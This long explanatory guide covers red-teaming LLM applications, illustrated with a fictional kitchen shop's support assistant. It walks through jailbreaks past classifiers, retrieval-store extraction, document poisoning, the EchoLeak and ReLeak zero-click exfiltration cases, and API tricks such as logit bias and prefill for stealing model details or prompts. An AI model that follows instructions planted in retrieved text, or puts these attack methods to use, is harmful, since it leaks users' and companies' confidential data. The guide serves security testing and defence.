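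Small mistakes in the system around a classifier can make even a good classifier ineffective. During the 2025 test of Constitutional Classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the replies, but a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words, after the flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the bug.

Scoring a reply at every token also creates many chances for a false alarm. If each token of a harmless reply had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a 500-token reply would trigger the filter about 5 per cent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens and use a running average in operation, so a single odd word has little effect.

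### Could a perfect filter exist?

Glukhov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter could catch everything, however well its developers trained it. A language model can follow instructions much as a computer runs a program, so a user can have it encode its answer and then decode the answer later. Computer scientists have long known that no general method can determine what every possible program will do, and Glukhov and colleagues show that the same limit applies to deciding whether a text has forbidden content. They also describe an attacker who asks a series of questions, each with an acceptable answer, and combines the answers into the forbidden result.

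*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by comparing the computing power of the filter and the model. Its proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographically seal a message so that opening it takes a known amount of work. A puzzle of difficulty *t* is quick to create, because the time needed grows only with the logarithm of *t*. Solving it takes about *t* sequential steps, so adding more computers hardly helps. If someone seals one of two messages at random, anyone limited to far fewer than *t* sequential steps (*t* raised to some power below 1) can't guess which message it is noticeably better than chance.

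Companies want filters to use much less computation than the models they protect. An attacker could therefore hide a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The filter can't distinguish a hidden request for a weapon from a hidden request for a recipe, so it must either pass both or block both.

One defense is to block both cryptographic puzzles and coded communication. Few customers of a kitchen shop have a good reason to send a cryptographic puzzle, and Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to reject attempts to set up coded communication. This is harder for a general-purpose coding assistant, whose users work with encoded data all the time. The proof also shows only that such models can exist, and doesn't measure how well any particular product solves puzzles while still giving useful answers. The loss of accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues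 measured suggests that disguising messages makes a model's answers less accurate, although this effect may shrink as models improve.

The proof about puzzles applies to filters that check the prompt before the model answers. A probe instead reads the model's activations as it answers, when the hidden request may have become recognisable. The paper concludes that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety, which is an argument for using the model's internal state. Probes can't guarantee safety either, but they don't have to solve the puzzle separately.

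Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. That aim is compatible with both theoretical results. It doesn't address an attacker who collects acceptable answers one by one, since no single exchange contains anything to block. A company could detect that attacker only by looking at the questions together, and even then they might look like a student's questions.

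## How do internal data and tools change what a tester can reach?

A filter can only block a secret it detects. The shop can avoid that problem by keeping the secret out of the model's context. Its success depends mostly on how the assistant searches the document store and whose permissions the search uses.

### How a passage gets into the context

Before a customer asks anything, software splits each document into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to chunks with similar meanings. The store keeps each chunk's text and vector. Careful developers also include a label recording who may read the original document.

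When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector *q*. The search compares *q* with each chunk's vector *d*, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The search ranks the chunks and returns the best *k*, which the application inserts into the context.

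The permission check can come before or after the ranking. Suppose the shop's store has 2,000 chunks and *k* is 5. If the software searches only the chunks that the customer may read, the customer gets the best five of those. If it picks the best five overall and then removes the forbidden ones, the customer may be left with one or none, even though the store holds a useful answer they are allowed to read. Some applications skip the permission check, insert all five chunks into the prompt, and tell the model not to reveal the confidential ones.

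### Whose permissions does the search use?

A customer whose refund is late asks the assistant what makes a claim suspicious. The best match in the document store is a staff note saying that the shop investigates anyone who makes three claims in a year.

In one version of the assistant, the search runs with the customer's permissions, which cover the returns policy and the published warranty sheets, so the staff note never enters the context. The customer can rephrase the question, ask for a translation or jailbreak the model and still won't get the note, because the model can't repeat text it never received. This also makes the assistant less capable, because it can't use the notes to sort claims.

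In the other version, the search uses one service account that can read the whole store, whoever is asking. This is simpler to build because the developers don't have to pass each customer's identity to the store. But the note is now in the context, so keeping it from the customer depends on the model following its instructions. The output filter is a backup, but it might miss a paraphrase. If the model withheld the note in 999 of every 1,000 such conversations, it would disclose it in about five of 5,000.

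Harang likewise says the correct way to stop a model from leaking data is to withhold the data from it.

In the order lookup, the model supplies the order number, and a customer can prompt it to supply someone else's. If the shop's code looks up any number it receives, the customer with order 4821 can read the address on order 4822. Safer code takes the customer's identity from the login session, which the model can't alter, and returns the order only if it belongs to that customer.

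This protection fails if an attacker can change the identity. A researcher described such a case in LangSmith Agent Builder, a service for making AI agents (0xn3va, in *Executing AI agent on behalf another user in LangSmith Agent Builder (Resolved)*). A chain of flaws let one user run an agent as another, and so reach any Slack, Gmail or Google Calendar account that the victim had connected. Better safety training for the model would not have prevented this. The company behind LangSmith fixed the flaws within hours and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

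Searching with the user's permissions also works only if the permissions are right. Harang found that people are terrible at setting and maintaining them, and that retrieval systems are very good at search. A salary list that every employee has permission to open may go unnoticed for years until somebody asks an assistant about pay and it finds the list. He advises companies to exclude messy sources from the search until they have cleaned them up, and to use the assistant to find badly secured documents.

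### Four kinds of access to the data

| Access | What the person can do | Failures it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Send messages and read replies | Extraction of the document store, disclosure of other users' data, misuse of tools |
| Holding an account | Ask the same questions with known permissions | Disclosure across users, wrong permissions |
| Planting a document | Write text that the model may read later | Indirect prompt injection, poisoned answers, misuse of tools in somebody else's session |
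| Reading the store or its logs | Open files and records directly | Badly secured documents, private data in logs, tool calls that never appear in the chat |

A tester who uses an account with known permissions knows what the assistant should return. If the assistant gives a customer's account a document that only staff may read, the tester knows it is a leak. An internal-looking document returned to an anonymous visitor is harder to judge, because the shop might have meant to publish it.

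### How much can a person extract by asking?

*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even simple requests can lead a model to repeat the passages it has retrieved. In the paper's attack, SECRET, the attacker asks for exact copies in a format that lets a program separate the documents. The researchers kept the request general. To tailor it to the application's template, an attacker would first have to extract the system prompt.

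The size of the store affects what share of it an attacker can take. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extracted text from the documents behind all 25 custom GPTs they tried, with at most two questions each. With 100 questions, they recovered 41 per cent of a 77,000-word book but only 3 per cent of a 1,569,000-word collection. That 3 per cent still came to about 47,000 words, compared with 32,000 from the book.

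At the shop, a customer would need at least 400 questions to see all 2,000 chunks, five at a time. If each question returned five chunks at random, the customer would need about 1,200 questions to see 95 per cent of them. Real questions would need to be more numerous still, because they return popular chunks repeatedly. *SNAPRAG* (2026) presents software that creates new questions by changing individual tokens on the attacker's own computer, so the attacker doesn't need another language model to write them.

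An outside attacker can't measure what share of the document store they have extracted, because they don't know how many documents it contains. The shop can measure this by comparing the replies with the documents. A tester who has only the chat should therefore report how many passages they extracted and how many questions it took, and leave the percentage to someone who can count the documents.

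### 129 failures, then a leak

In *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), published by the French security company Quarkslab on 26 November 2026, one of the company's testers describes an attack on a support assistant that a customer had built but not yet released to the public. Asking the assistant for information failed, but asking for a different format worked.

The testers made more than 200 attempts. In the first 129, they asked the assistant to reveal something about itself, and each time it refused or gave nothing away. They hid these questions inside legitimate ones, disguised the wording, gave the assistant a role to play, and supplied fake debugging records and fake tool results.

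They then switched from asking for information to specifying the answer's format, requesting raw structured data of the kind programs exchange instead of prose. The first such attempt also failed, but attempt 131 got something back.

From there, the testers learned most of the assistant's internal structure, including that a router passed each question to one of several specialised agents. They obtained the agents' configuration, the tools, the arguments the assistant sent to those tools, and the output of its safety classifier. They also obtained retrieved documents, including internal procedures written for support staff, and needed only a small script to collect the knowledge base subject by subject. They did not obtain the system prompt, despite hundreds of attempts.

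As El Yadini explains it, a guardrail written in the system prompt checks the user's question but not the assistant's answer. The guardrail made the assistant refuse questions about itself, but the assistant didn't treat a request for a format as one of them. Sahu and colleagues had found the same weakness in defenses that protect system prompts. At the shop, a prose answer might give only the day the kettle left the warehouse, while the raw order record also has a field marking the customer as a suspected fraudster.

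Quarkslab proposes filtering the output, which El Yadini calls the only fix that holds. Filtering works well for tool calls and classifier results, because the application's code can recognise and remove them before replying, but less well for internal procedures, which a model can paraphrase. If customers aren't supposed to read those procedures, a search with the customer's own permissions would keep them out of every reply, in any format. The shop could also have its order lookup return only the fields a customer may see.

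For confidentiality, Quarkslab demonstrates the flaws on a reconstruction, the support assistant of a fictional health insurer called MediFail Health. It has five agents, four tools and four invented procedures, and runs on GPT-4.1-mini because the testers never learned which model the customer used. El Yadini says the lab is simpler than the real target and shows how the attack works, not how often it succeeds. The published account therefore gives no success rate for the real assistant, although the testers repeated promising requests in fresh sessions until they could reproduce the results reliably.

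If the team had stopped after 129 attempts, its report might have described the assistant as well protected. Even if those attempts had all been identical and independent, they would have ruled out only success rates above about 2.3 per cent, and only for that kind of request.

### Planting a document

The shop's supplier, who can add a warranty sheet but can't open the store, has what *Retrieved But Not Reliable* calls insert-only access. An attacker with this access needs two things to happen. The search has to retrieve the planted document, and the model then has to follow or believe it. The chance of success is

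P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(model affected | retrieved).

If the search returns the supplier's sheet for 20 per cent of questions about kettles, and the sheet changes the answer in half of those cases, the attack affects 10 per cent of the answers. A study that places the sheet directly in the context measures only how often the sheet changes the answer, so it would report 50 per cent.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested both steps together in *PoisonedRAG*. For each question they targeted, they added five false texts to collections of millions, and they got the wrong answer they wanted about 90 per cent of the time. One version of the method puts the question itself into the false text to make the two more similar (*RIPRAG*, 2025). The attacker has to guess roughly what people will ask, which a kettle supplier could do without much difficulty.

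Many other poisoning attacks use the search system's gradients or scores to improve the document, but an outsider rarely has these. *RIPRAG* uses only the application's answers, which the shop's supplier could get by chatting with the assistant as a customer. *KidnapRAG* (2026) assumes even less control. Its attacker publishes documents on the open web, where an assistant that writes its own search queries may find them, but the attacker can't control whether or when it does.

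Limiting an assistant's search to documents the user has permission to read doesn't stop poisoning, and can help an attacker target a specific person. Harang describes an attack in which someone silently shared a malicious Google document with one person. This gave the victim permission to read it, so only the victim's assistant included it in searches. He suggests searching only documents that the user or their organisation owns, and showing links to the sources in the answer.

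Planted text can also affect an agent after the conversation in which the model first reads it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports on work by the security company Forcepoint, published in August 2026. Hidden text on a web page was saved to an agent's long-term memory as a fact. The agent could retrieve it weeks later and trust it in unrelated tasks. A tester who plants a document and checks only the next reply would miss this.

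### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented case in a product that companies were already using. Copilot reads an employee's email and files to answer questions about them. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse the attack, which researchers at Aim Security had developed. The attacker has no account and can only send an employee an email.

The email contained instructions phrased as an ordinary business request to its human reader. Later, the employee asked Copilot a normal work question, and Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal material. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even know the email existed.

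Microsoft had several defences in place, and the attack got past each of them:

| Defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text | The email read like a message to a person |
| A filter that removed outside links from replies | It didn't recognise a less common way of writing a link |
| A browser rule that allowed images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch an outside address on request |

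Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers by May and published an advisory on 11 June, saying it knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so its search didn't break any permission rules. The attacker was in effect using the employee's permissions. Permission checks limit which documents the assistant can retrieve for a user, but they don't control where it sends those documents afterwards.

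*Compositional Threat Analysis* lists four ingredients of the attack: an email from outside, access to the company's content, a model that follows instructions in retrieved text, and a way for data to leave. Removing any one of them would have stopped it. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from trusted text, for instance by putting the outside text between tags and telling the model never to follow instructions in it. This works only if the model acts on the label, and tests by Ye and colleagues suggest it may not. Ordinary code can more reliably stop data from leaving. If the shop's website displayed every reply as plain text, a supplier's warranty sheet couldn't make a customer's browser leak the customer's address by loading an image.

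Copilot had a similar problem before EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral call the first real-world exploit of its kind. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 that let a planted email make Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The attack required the victim to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

### The same product a year later

On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required no click (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). Each began with an email that the victim never had to open. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how each attack sent data out by a different route. One again used an image, fetched by Microsoft's Bing service. Another had Copilot save a document with a link containing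 confidential data, and Microsoft's background software then opened the link. The last used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network connection.

Researchers got data out of this kind of sandbox even though Microsoft's documentation guarantees that it has no incoming or outgoing traffic, according to Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*. In the attack using saved documents, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. A tester who watched only the chat, or stopped recording when it closed, would not have seen the data leave.

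The researchers had AI agents write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between September and November, and Cato knows of no affected customers. Faisal reports Cato's view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in saying this, but the record supports its view. Another flaw, SearchLeak, had made it possible in June 2026 to steal Copilot data with one click (Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Microsoft closed individual routes, while Copilot's new abilities, such as writing files and running code, opened others.

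### Output that a program acts on

Harang advises developers to treat a model's output as if an attacker had written it whenever an application acts on that output. He describes an application that answered questions about a set of data. One model checked that the question was on topic, another wrote a short program to answer it, and the application ran the program in a restricted form of Python. The attackers built a message in layers, each aimed at one stage, and eventually ran their own commands on the machine. The application had also shown users the intermediate results, including those of the topic check. Harang advised blocking the release in the short term and, in the longer term, running such code in a temporary sandbox with no outside network access. ReLeak suggests that developers should test this measure as well.

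A tester may still be able to extract information through an assistant's tools when its chat replies are restricted. Praetorian, a security company, examined an assistant that gave only fixed replies in the chat window but also filled in forms based on the user's request. The testers used the form fields to extract the system prompt.

Sometimes the browser is the tool that acts on a reply. In another engagement, published in June 2026, Quarkslab got an assistant to include a small program in a reply, and the tester's browser ran it. The program alone affected only the tester's own conversation, but the testers combined it with ordinary web flaws, including poor handling of login tokens, to get from a low-privileged account to an administrator's. If they had tested only the model, they would have seen an odd reply but no harm.

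Nearly all of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, but there is some evidence of real attackers. Sekoia, a French security company, set up a decoy server running Flowise, a program for building AI applications. An intruder stole the credentials stored on it and tried to misuse its AI agent.

### Reading the records

Someone who can read the store or its logs can get private data without manipulating the model. Harang gives the example of an employee who keeps private notes on job candidates on a laptop and asks an assistant to summarise them. The log stores both the summary and the prompt, which includes long excerpts from the notes. Anyone who can open the log can read those excerpts, even if they don't have permission to open the original files.

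Logs also collect many users' data in one place. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (October 2026) reported that the news site Cybernews had found an exposed storage area belonging to 302.ai, an AI service. The storage area held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Cybernews didn't confirm any malicious access.

A hired tester doesn't need to attack anything to check whether chat logs expose restricted documents. The tester can compare the list of people who can read the logs with the list of people who can read the documents. At the shop, the analyst who reads chat logs to improve the assistant may find quotes from notes on suspicious claims that the analyst has no right to see.

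### Canary documents and paired accounts

A tester can plant canaries in the document store as well as in the system prompt. Each group of documents needs its own canary if its readers differ from those of other groups. In the shop's staff notes, the tester might add a note with a unique string and a rule that claims for a particular teapot, which the shop doesn't sell, require a photograph of the lid. A model that leaks the note may drop the string, as in the tests by Gakh and Bahsi, but the rule is more likely to survive a paraphrase or a translation.

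The tester first signs in as a member of staff and asks about the teapot. If the answer doesn't mention the lid, the search can't find the document, and a customer's failure to get it wouldn't show that access is restricted. The tester then asks the same question from a customer's account and looks for the canary in the reply and in the logs.

| Where the canary turns up for the customer | What the tester can conclude |
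|---|---|
| Nowhere | The permission check worked for this question |
| Only in the retrieved passages | The check failed, and the model or a filter withheld the document this time |
| In the reply | A customer can read staff documents |
| In a tool call or a request to an outside site | Data can leave without appearing in the chat |

A tester with the logs can prove that the permission check failed from one entry showing the staff note among a customer's search results, because a check in ordinary code should give the same result every time. A tester who sees only the chat has to repeat the question many times.

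A tester can use paired accounts to check whether the application keeps each user's data private from other users. The tester creates two customers with one order each, then signs in as the first and asks about the second's order. The same test works for two suppliers with unpublished sheets. The tester should also withdraw an account's access to a document and ask for it again, both in a new conversation and in the old one, where earlier messages may still contain the document.

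When the first customer asks about the second's order and the model refuses, there are three possible explanations. The model may not have called the order lookup, in which case the test did not check the code. It may have sent the other customer's order number and the code may have rejected the request, which is the result the shop wants. Or the code may have returned the record and the model withheld it, which is a serious flaw even though it did no damage this time. To tell these cases apart, the engineer needs a log of the tool's name, its arguments, the identity under which the code ran, and what the code returned. The engineer can also test the code without the model by calling the lookup directly with the first customer's identity and the second's order number.

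To test planted documents, the tester can upload a warranty sheet containing an instruction to add a harmless phrase to answers, then ask ordinary questions from another account. The log shows how often the search retrieved the sheet, and the replies show how often the model followed the instruction. The shop's own logs may not record everything. In ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, the stolen data left from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and company network might have recorded nothing, as *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out. A canary web address, which alerts the tester whenever anything opens it, would catch a request sent from those servers if the tester keeps watching after the chat ends.

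The tester should do all this on a copy of the store where possible, and delete the canaries afterwards. Otherwise the assistant may later give real staff an instruction from a canary, such as to ask for a photograph of a lid.

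## How do API features and restrictions change a test?

Before the shop gives a hired tester an account, the tester can practise on the same model through the provider's chat website or its developer API. The shop's application, the website and the API may all use the same model name, but the model may refuse a request in one and answer it in another.

### Chat product and API

| | Provider's chat product | Developer API |
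|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider's | The caller's, sometimes added to a default |
| Filters | The product's own | Depend on the company that hosts the model |
| Tools | The provider's choice | Mostly the caller's choice |
| Settings such as randomness | Fixed | Partly open to the caller |
| Version | Usually undisclosed | A dated version, or a name that moves to newer ones |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven of them also run a chatbot, but none discloses which dated version of the model the chatbot uses. So if a jailbreak works in the chatbot but fails through the API, a tester can't tell whether the version, the system prompt or a filter made the difference.

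OpenAI partly remedies this with chat-latest, an API model name that points to the newest model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company moved the name to a new version on 7 October and again on 24 November, and it recommends other models for finished products. A tester who uses chat-latest is testing something close to ChatGPT's model, without the rest of the product. Two tests a month apart may also reach different models.

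A model's behaviour can also depend on which company hosts it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so GPT-5 can behave differently on the two services. Hosts also differ in quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Together AI discloses that it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose its format for the same weights.

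### Did the model change after the test?

Some model names in an API are aliases, which the provider can point at a new model at any time. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in 19 months. The shop's engineer can avoid this by requesting a fixed version where the provider offers one, but still has to trust that the provider is serving that version. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider confirm that the system answering a request is the one in the published safety evaluation. They worked only from public information, so this doesn't show that any provider made a secret change.

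Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 API endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) and asked for a one-token reply with log-probabilities. Log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because other customers' requests share the same hardware, so they averaged each token's log-probability over 24 replies and over the next 24, then took the mean absolute difference across tokens. They reported a change if that difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A difference of 1.0 means that a token's probability has typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the test would have missed smaller changes.

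The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, if changes come at random, there is about a 35 per cent chance that a system tested six months ago has since changed. The rate varied widely, with nine changes at Fireworks and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or a new hidden prompt. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier cases, two providers didn't answer and two declined to give details, although one of the two that declined, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

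In an often-repeated example of drift, the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites this as a drop "without any version change", but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the original study explicitly compared two different versions. The finding shows why the shop should retest before it upgrades, but it isn't evidence of a secret change.

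A provider could also sell one model and serve another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists three possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a quantised or fine-tuned copy, or a different company's model. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that does this for only a fraction of requests. If a substitute handled one request in ten, a tester who sent 20 messages would have a 12 per cent chance of never reaching it. The tester might also misread a 5 per cent attack success rate, because the advertised model may occasionally fail, or a weaker model may be answering one request in 20 and failing every time.

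An API can behave differently from a tester's own copy of the model even when the provider is honest, because providers choose their own randomness settings, default system prompts and software, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* therefore warns against comparing an API with a single reference setup.

### Randomness and probabilities

For each possible next token, a model computes a raw score called a logit. The software turns the logits *z* into probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*:

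P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a customer demands 400 euros, and the shop's model has two likely ways to begin its reply. The token that starts a refusal has a logit 3.0 higher than the token that starts a promise. The probability of a promise is then 4.7 per cent at a temperature of 1, 0.25 per cent at 0.5, and 18 per cent at 2. A tester who sent 100 messages at 0.5 would have a 78 per cent chance of seeing no promises, while the shop's customers, at a temperature of 1, would get about five promises in every 100 replies.

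Providers are removing the temperature setting. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't accept a custom temperature. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from its Python library in August (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Removing the setting makes different people's tests easier to compare, but testers can no longer raise the temperature to look for rare failures.

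Support also varies within a model family, according to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user found by testing that the chat version of GPT-5 accepted a logit bias but didn't return log-probabilities. Another found that GPT-5 nano rejected a temperature of 0.1.

Log-probabilities let a tester read the 4.7 per cent from a single reply. Without them, a tester would need about 3,000 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a token with a probability of 0.1 per cent at least once. Charnock and colleagues recommend log-probabilities to evaluators because they reduce random variation in results. However, an API usually returns them for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, and a reply that begins with a promising word can still end in a refusal.

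An attacker can also use log-probabilities to tell whether a change of wording helped. If the change raises the probability of a promise from 0.1 to 2 per cent, the attacker knows it helped, even though almost every reply is still a refusal. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log-probabilities. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues could get them from 23 per cent of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter.

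### Measuring a hidden gap

Logit bias is a number, set by the caller, that the software adds to a chosen token's logit before picking the next token. Developers use it to ban a word or to steer a model towards a fixed set of answers. Verma and colleagues single it out among API settings because it can reveal token probabilities.

Suppose the API returns only the most likely token, A, and a researcher wants to know how far its logit is above that of another token, B. The true gap is 3.0, but the researcher knows only that it lies between 0 and 16. The researcher adds 8 to B's logit, and the API returns B, so the gap is less than 8. Adding 4 also produces B. Adding 2 produces A, so the gap lies between 2 and 4. Each query halves the range, so its width after *n* queries is 16/2ⁿ. That is 0.016 after 10 queries and 0.008 after 11, so finding the gap to within 0.01 takes 11 queries.

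*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) described this kind of search. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, measuring every gap for one prompt takes about 1.1 million queries. If the API also returns log-probabilities for the top five tokens, each query can compare four new tokens with a reference token, so 25,000 queries are enough.

### How the logits revealed a model's width

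In March 2024, two groups showed that these measurements revealed a fact that companies kept secret. Just before a model computes its logits, it has summarised the text so far in a hidden vector *h* of *d* numbers. The number *d* is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix *W*, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and *d* columns:

*z* = *W h*

If *d* were 2, every logit vector would be a weighted sum of the two columns of *W*. All the logit vectors would then lie in one plane, however large the vocabulary, and any two that point in different directions could be combined to produce any other.

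The same holds for any width *d*. Suppose a researcher collects logit vectors for *n* different prompts and makes them the columns of a matrix *Q*. Then *Q* = *W H*, where the columns of *H* are the *n* hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a mixture of the others, and the rank of *Q* can't exceed *d*. If the prompts are varied enough, each new vector raises the rank by one until it reaches *d*, so the researcher needs somewhat more than *d* vectors to see it stop rising.

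Rounding errors prevent an exact count of the independent directions in the collected vectors. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore calculated singular values, which measure how much the vectors vary in each of these directions, and looked for the point where the values fall almost to zero. They first tried this on open models. For one with a width of 2,048, they got 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model did use only 757 dimensions.

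With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked five of its commercial models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

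OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers also recovered the matrix *W* for ada and babbage, but only up to multiplication by an unknown *d*-by-*d* matrix. Many different pairs of *W* and *H* give the same logits, so no number of queries could identify *W* exactly.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently studied gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The singular values they measured fell sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They made an informed guess that the model's true width was 4,096, because companies usually choose powers of two and faulty replies would only have pushed the measurement up.

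The stolen information was of little immediate use. A model's width suggests its total size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no practical consequence of knowing the last layer and no obvious way to recover the earlier layers. Finlayson and colleagues saw a benefit for customers, who can use the space that contains a model's logits as a signature to detect changes. If the logits change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained the last layer as well.

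OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The attack cost about ten times less with both logit bias and log-probabilities, so one defence was to forbid using both in the same request. Finlayson and colleagues objected that attackers could still use the slow binary search if an API hid only log-probabilities. Removing logit bias would have blocked every method they knew, but it would also have hurt developers who relied on it. OpenAI's later reasoning models, up to GPT-5.2, reject both settings, according to *OpenAI Chat Completions*, a third-party reference.

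### Recovering a prompt from its probabilities

Log-probabilities can also reveal the text that came before them. Morris and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The swap changed the probabilities slightly, even when the word was far back in the text. Most of the differences were among unlikely tokens, which almost never appear in a single reply but are included in the full list of probabilities.

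The researchers trained a small language model to reconstruct the prompt from one such list, which has 32,000 entries for Llama 2. It recovered 27 per cent of unfamiliar prompts exactly from the 7-billion-parameter base model and 23 per cent from the chat version. The best of 20 handwritten requests for the chat version to repeat its hidden prompt recovered none exactly.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, raised the figure for the chat version to 51 per cent with the same mathematics that had revealed the models' width. Since a vector of *d* numbers determines the whole list of probabilities, they needed only about 4,200 of the 32,000 at each step. They could therefore use up to 64 steps of the reply instead of one. Later steps help because some parts of the prompt may not affect the reply until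 well into it.

Results depended heavily on the kind of prompt. The method recovered 60 per cent of programming requests exactly but only 13 per cent of a set of conversational ones. On a newer model, Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered 33 per cent of prompts like those it had trained on. Morris and colleagues also limited their prompts to 64 tokens, far shorter than most commercial system prompts, so we can't use these percentages to predict how much of the shop's prompt an attacker would get.

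Neither the shop's customer nor an outside developer could attempt this. The customer sees only text, which is enough for the much rougher reconstruction that output2prompt produces. The developer may see log-probabilities, but only for prompts the developer wrote. An attacker would need thousands of probabilities computed under the shop's own prompt, so they would also have to control logit bias. The shop could accidentally allow this if its website passed a visitor's API settings straight to the provider and returned the raw response.

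### Starting the reply, or fixing its form

Some APIs let the caller write the first words of the model's reply, a feature called prefill. The model then continues as if it had written those words itself. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide, recommended prefill for skipping introductions and keeping a fixed format. It also helps attackers, because models usually refuse in their opening words and a refusal becomes less likely once the reply has begun as an answer. A customer typing into a shop's chat box can't prefill the reply, so a successful prefill attack through the API doesn't show that the shop's website is vulnerable.

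Claude models from version 4.6 onwards don't accept prefill on any host, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Since April 2026, Agno's software for building AI agents has added a user message whenever a conversation with one of these models ends with an assistant message. A tester who ran an old prefill attack through Agno could get an ordinary refusal and record that Claude had resisted the attack, even though the attack never took place.

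Anthropic recommends structured outputs instead, which force a reply to follow a format that the developer defines. Quarkslab's testers could only ask for a format, and the model could have ignored the request. If the shop's enforced format has a field for a refund amount and none for an explanation, the model can't refuse in words, so a tester who counts refusals will find none. The format can also work as a safeguard. If a field accepts only "refund within limit" or "pass to staff", the model can't use it to promise 400 euros.

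A related feature, forced tool choice, makes the model call a tool even when it otherwise wouldn't. A tester could use it to check what happens after a bad decision without first persuading the model to make one. Anthropic withdrew it for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, so a tester of that model has to call the shop's code directly.

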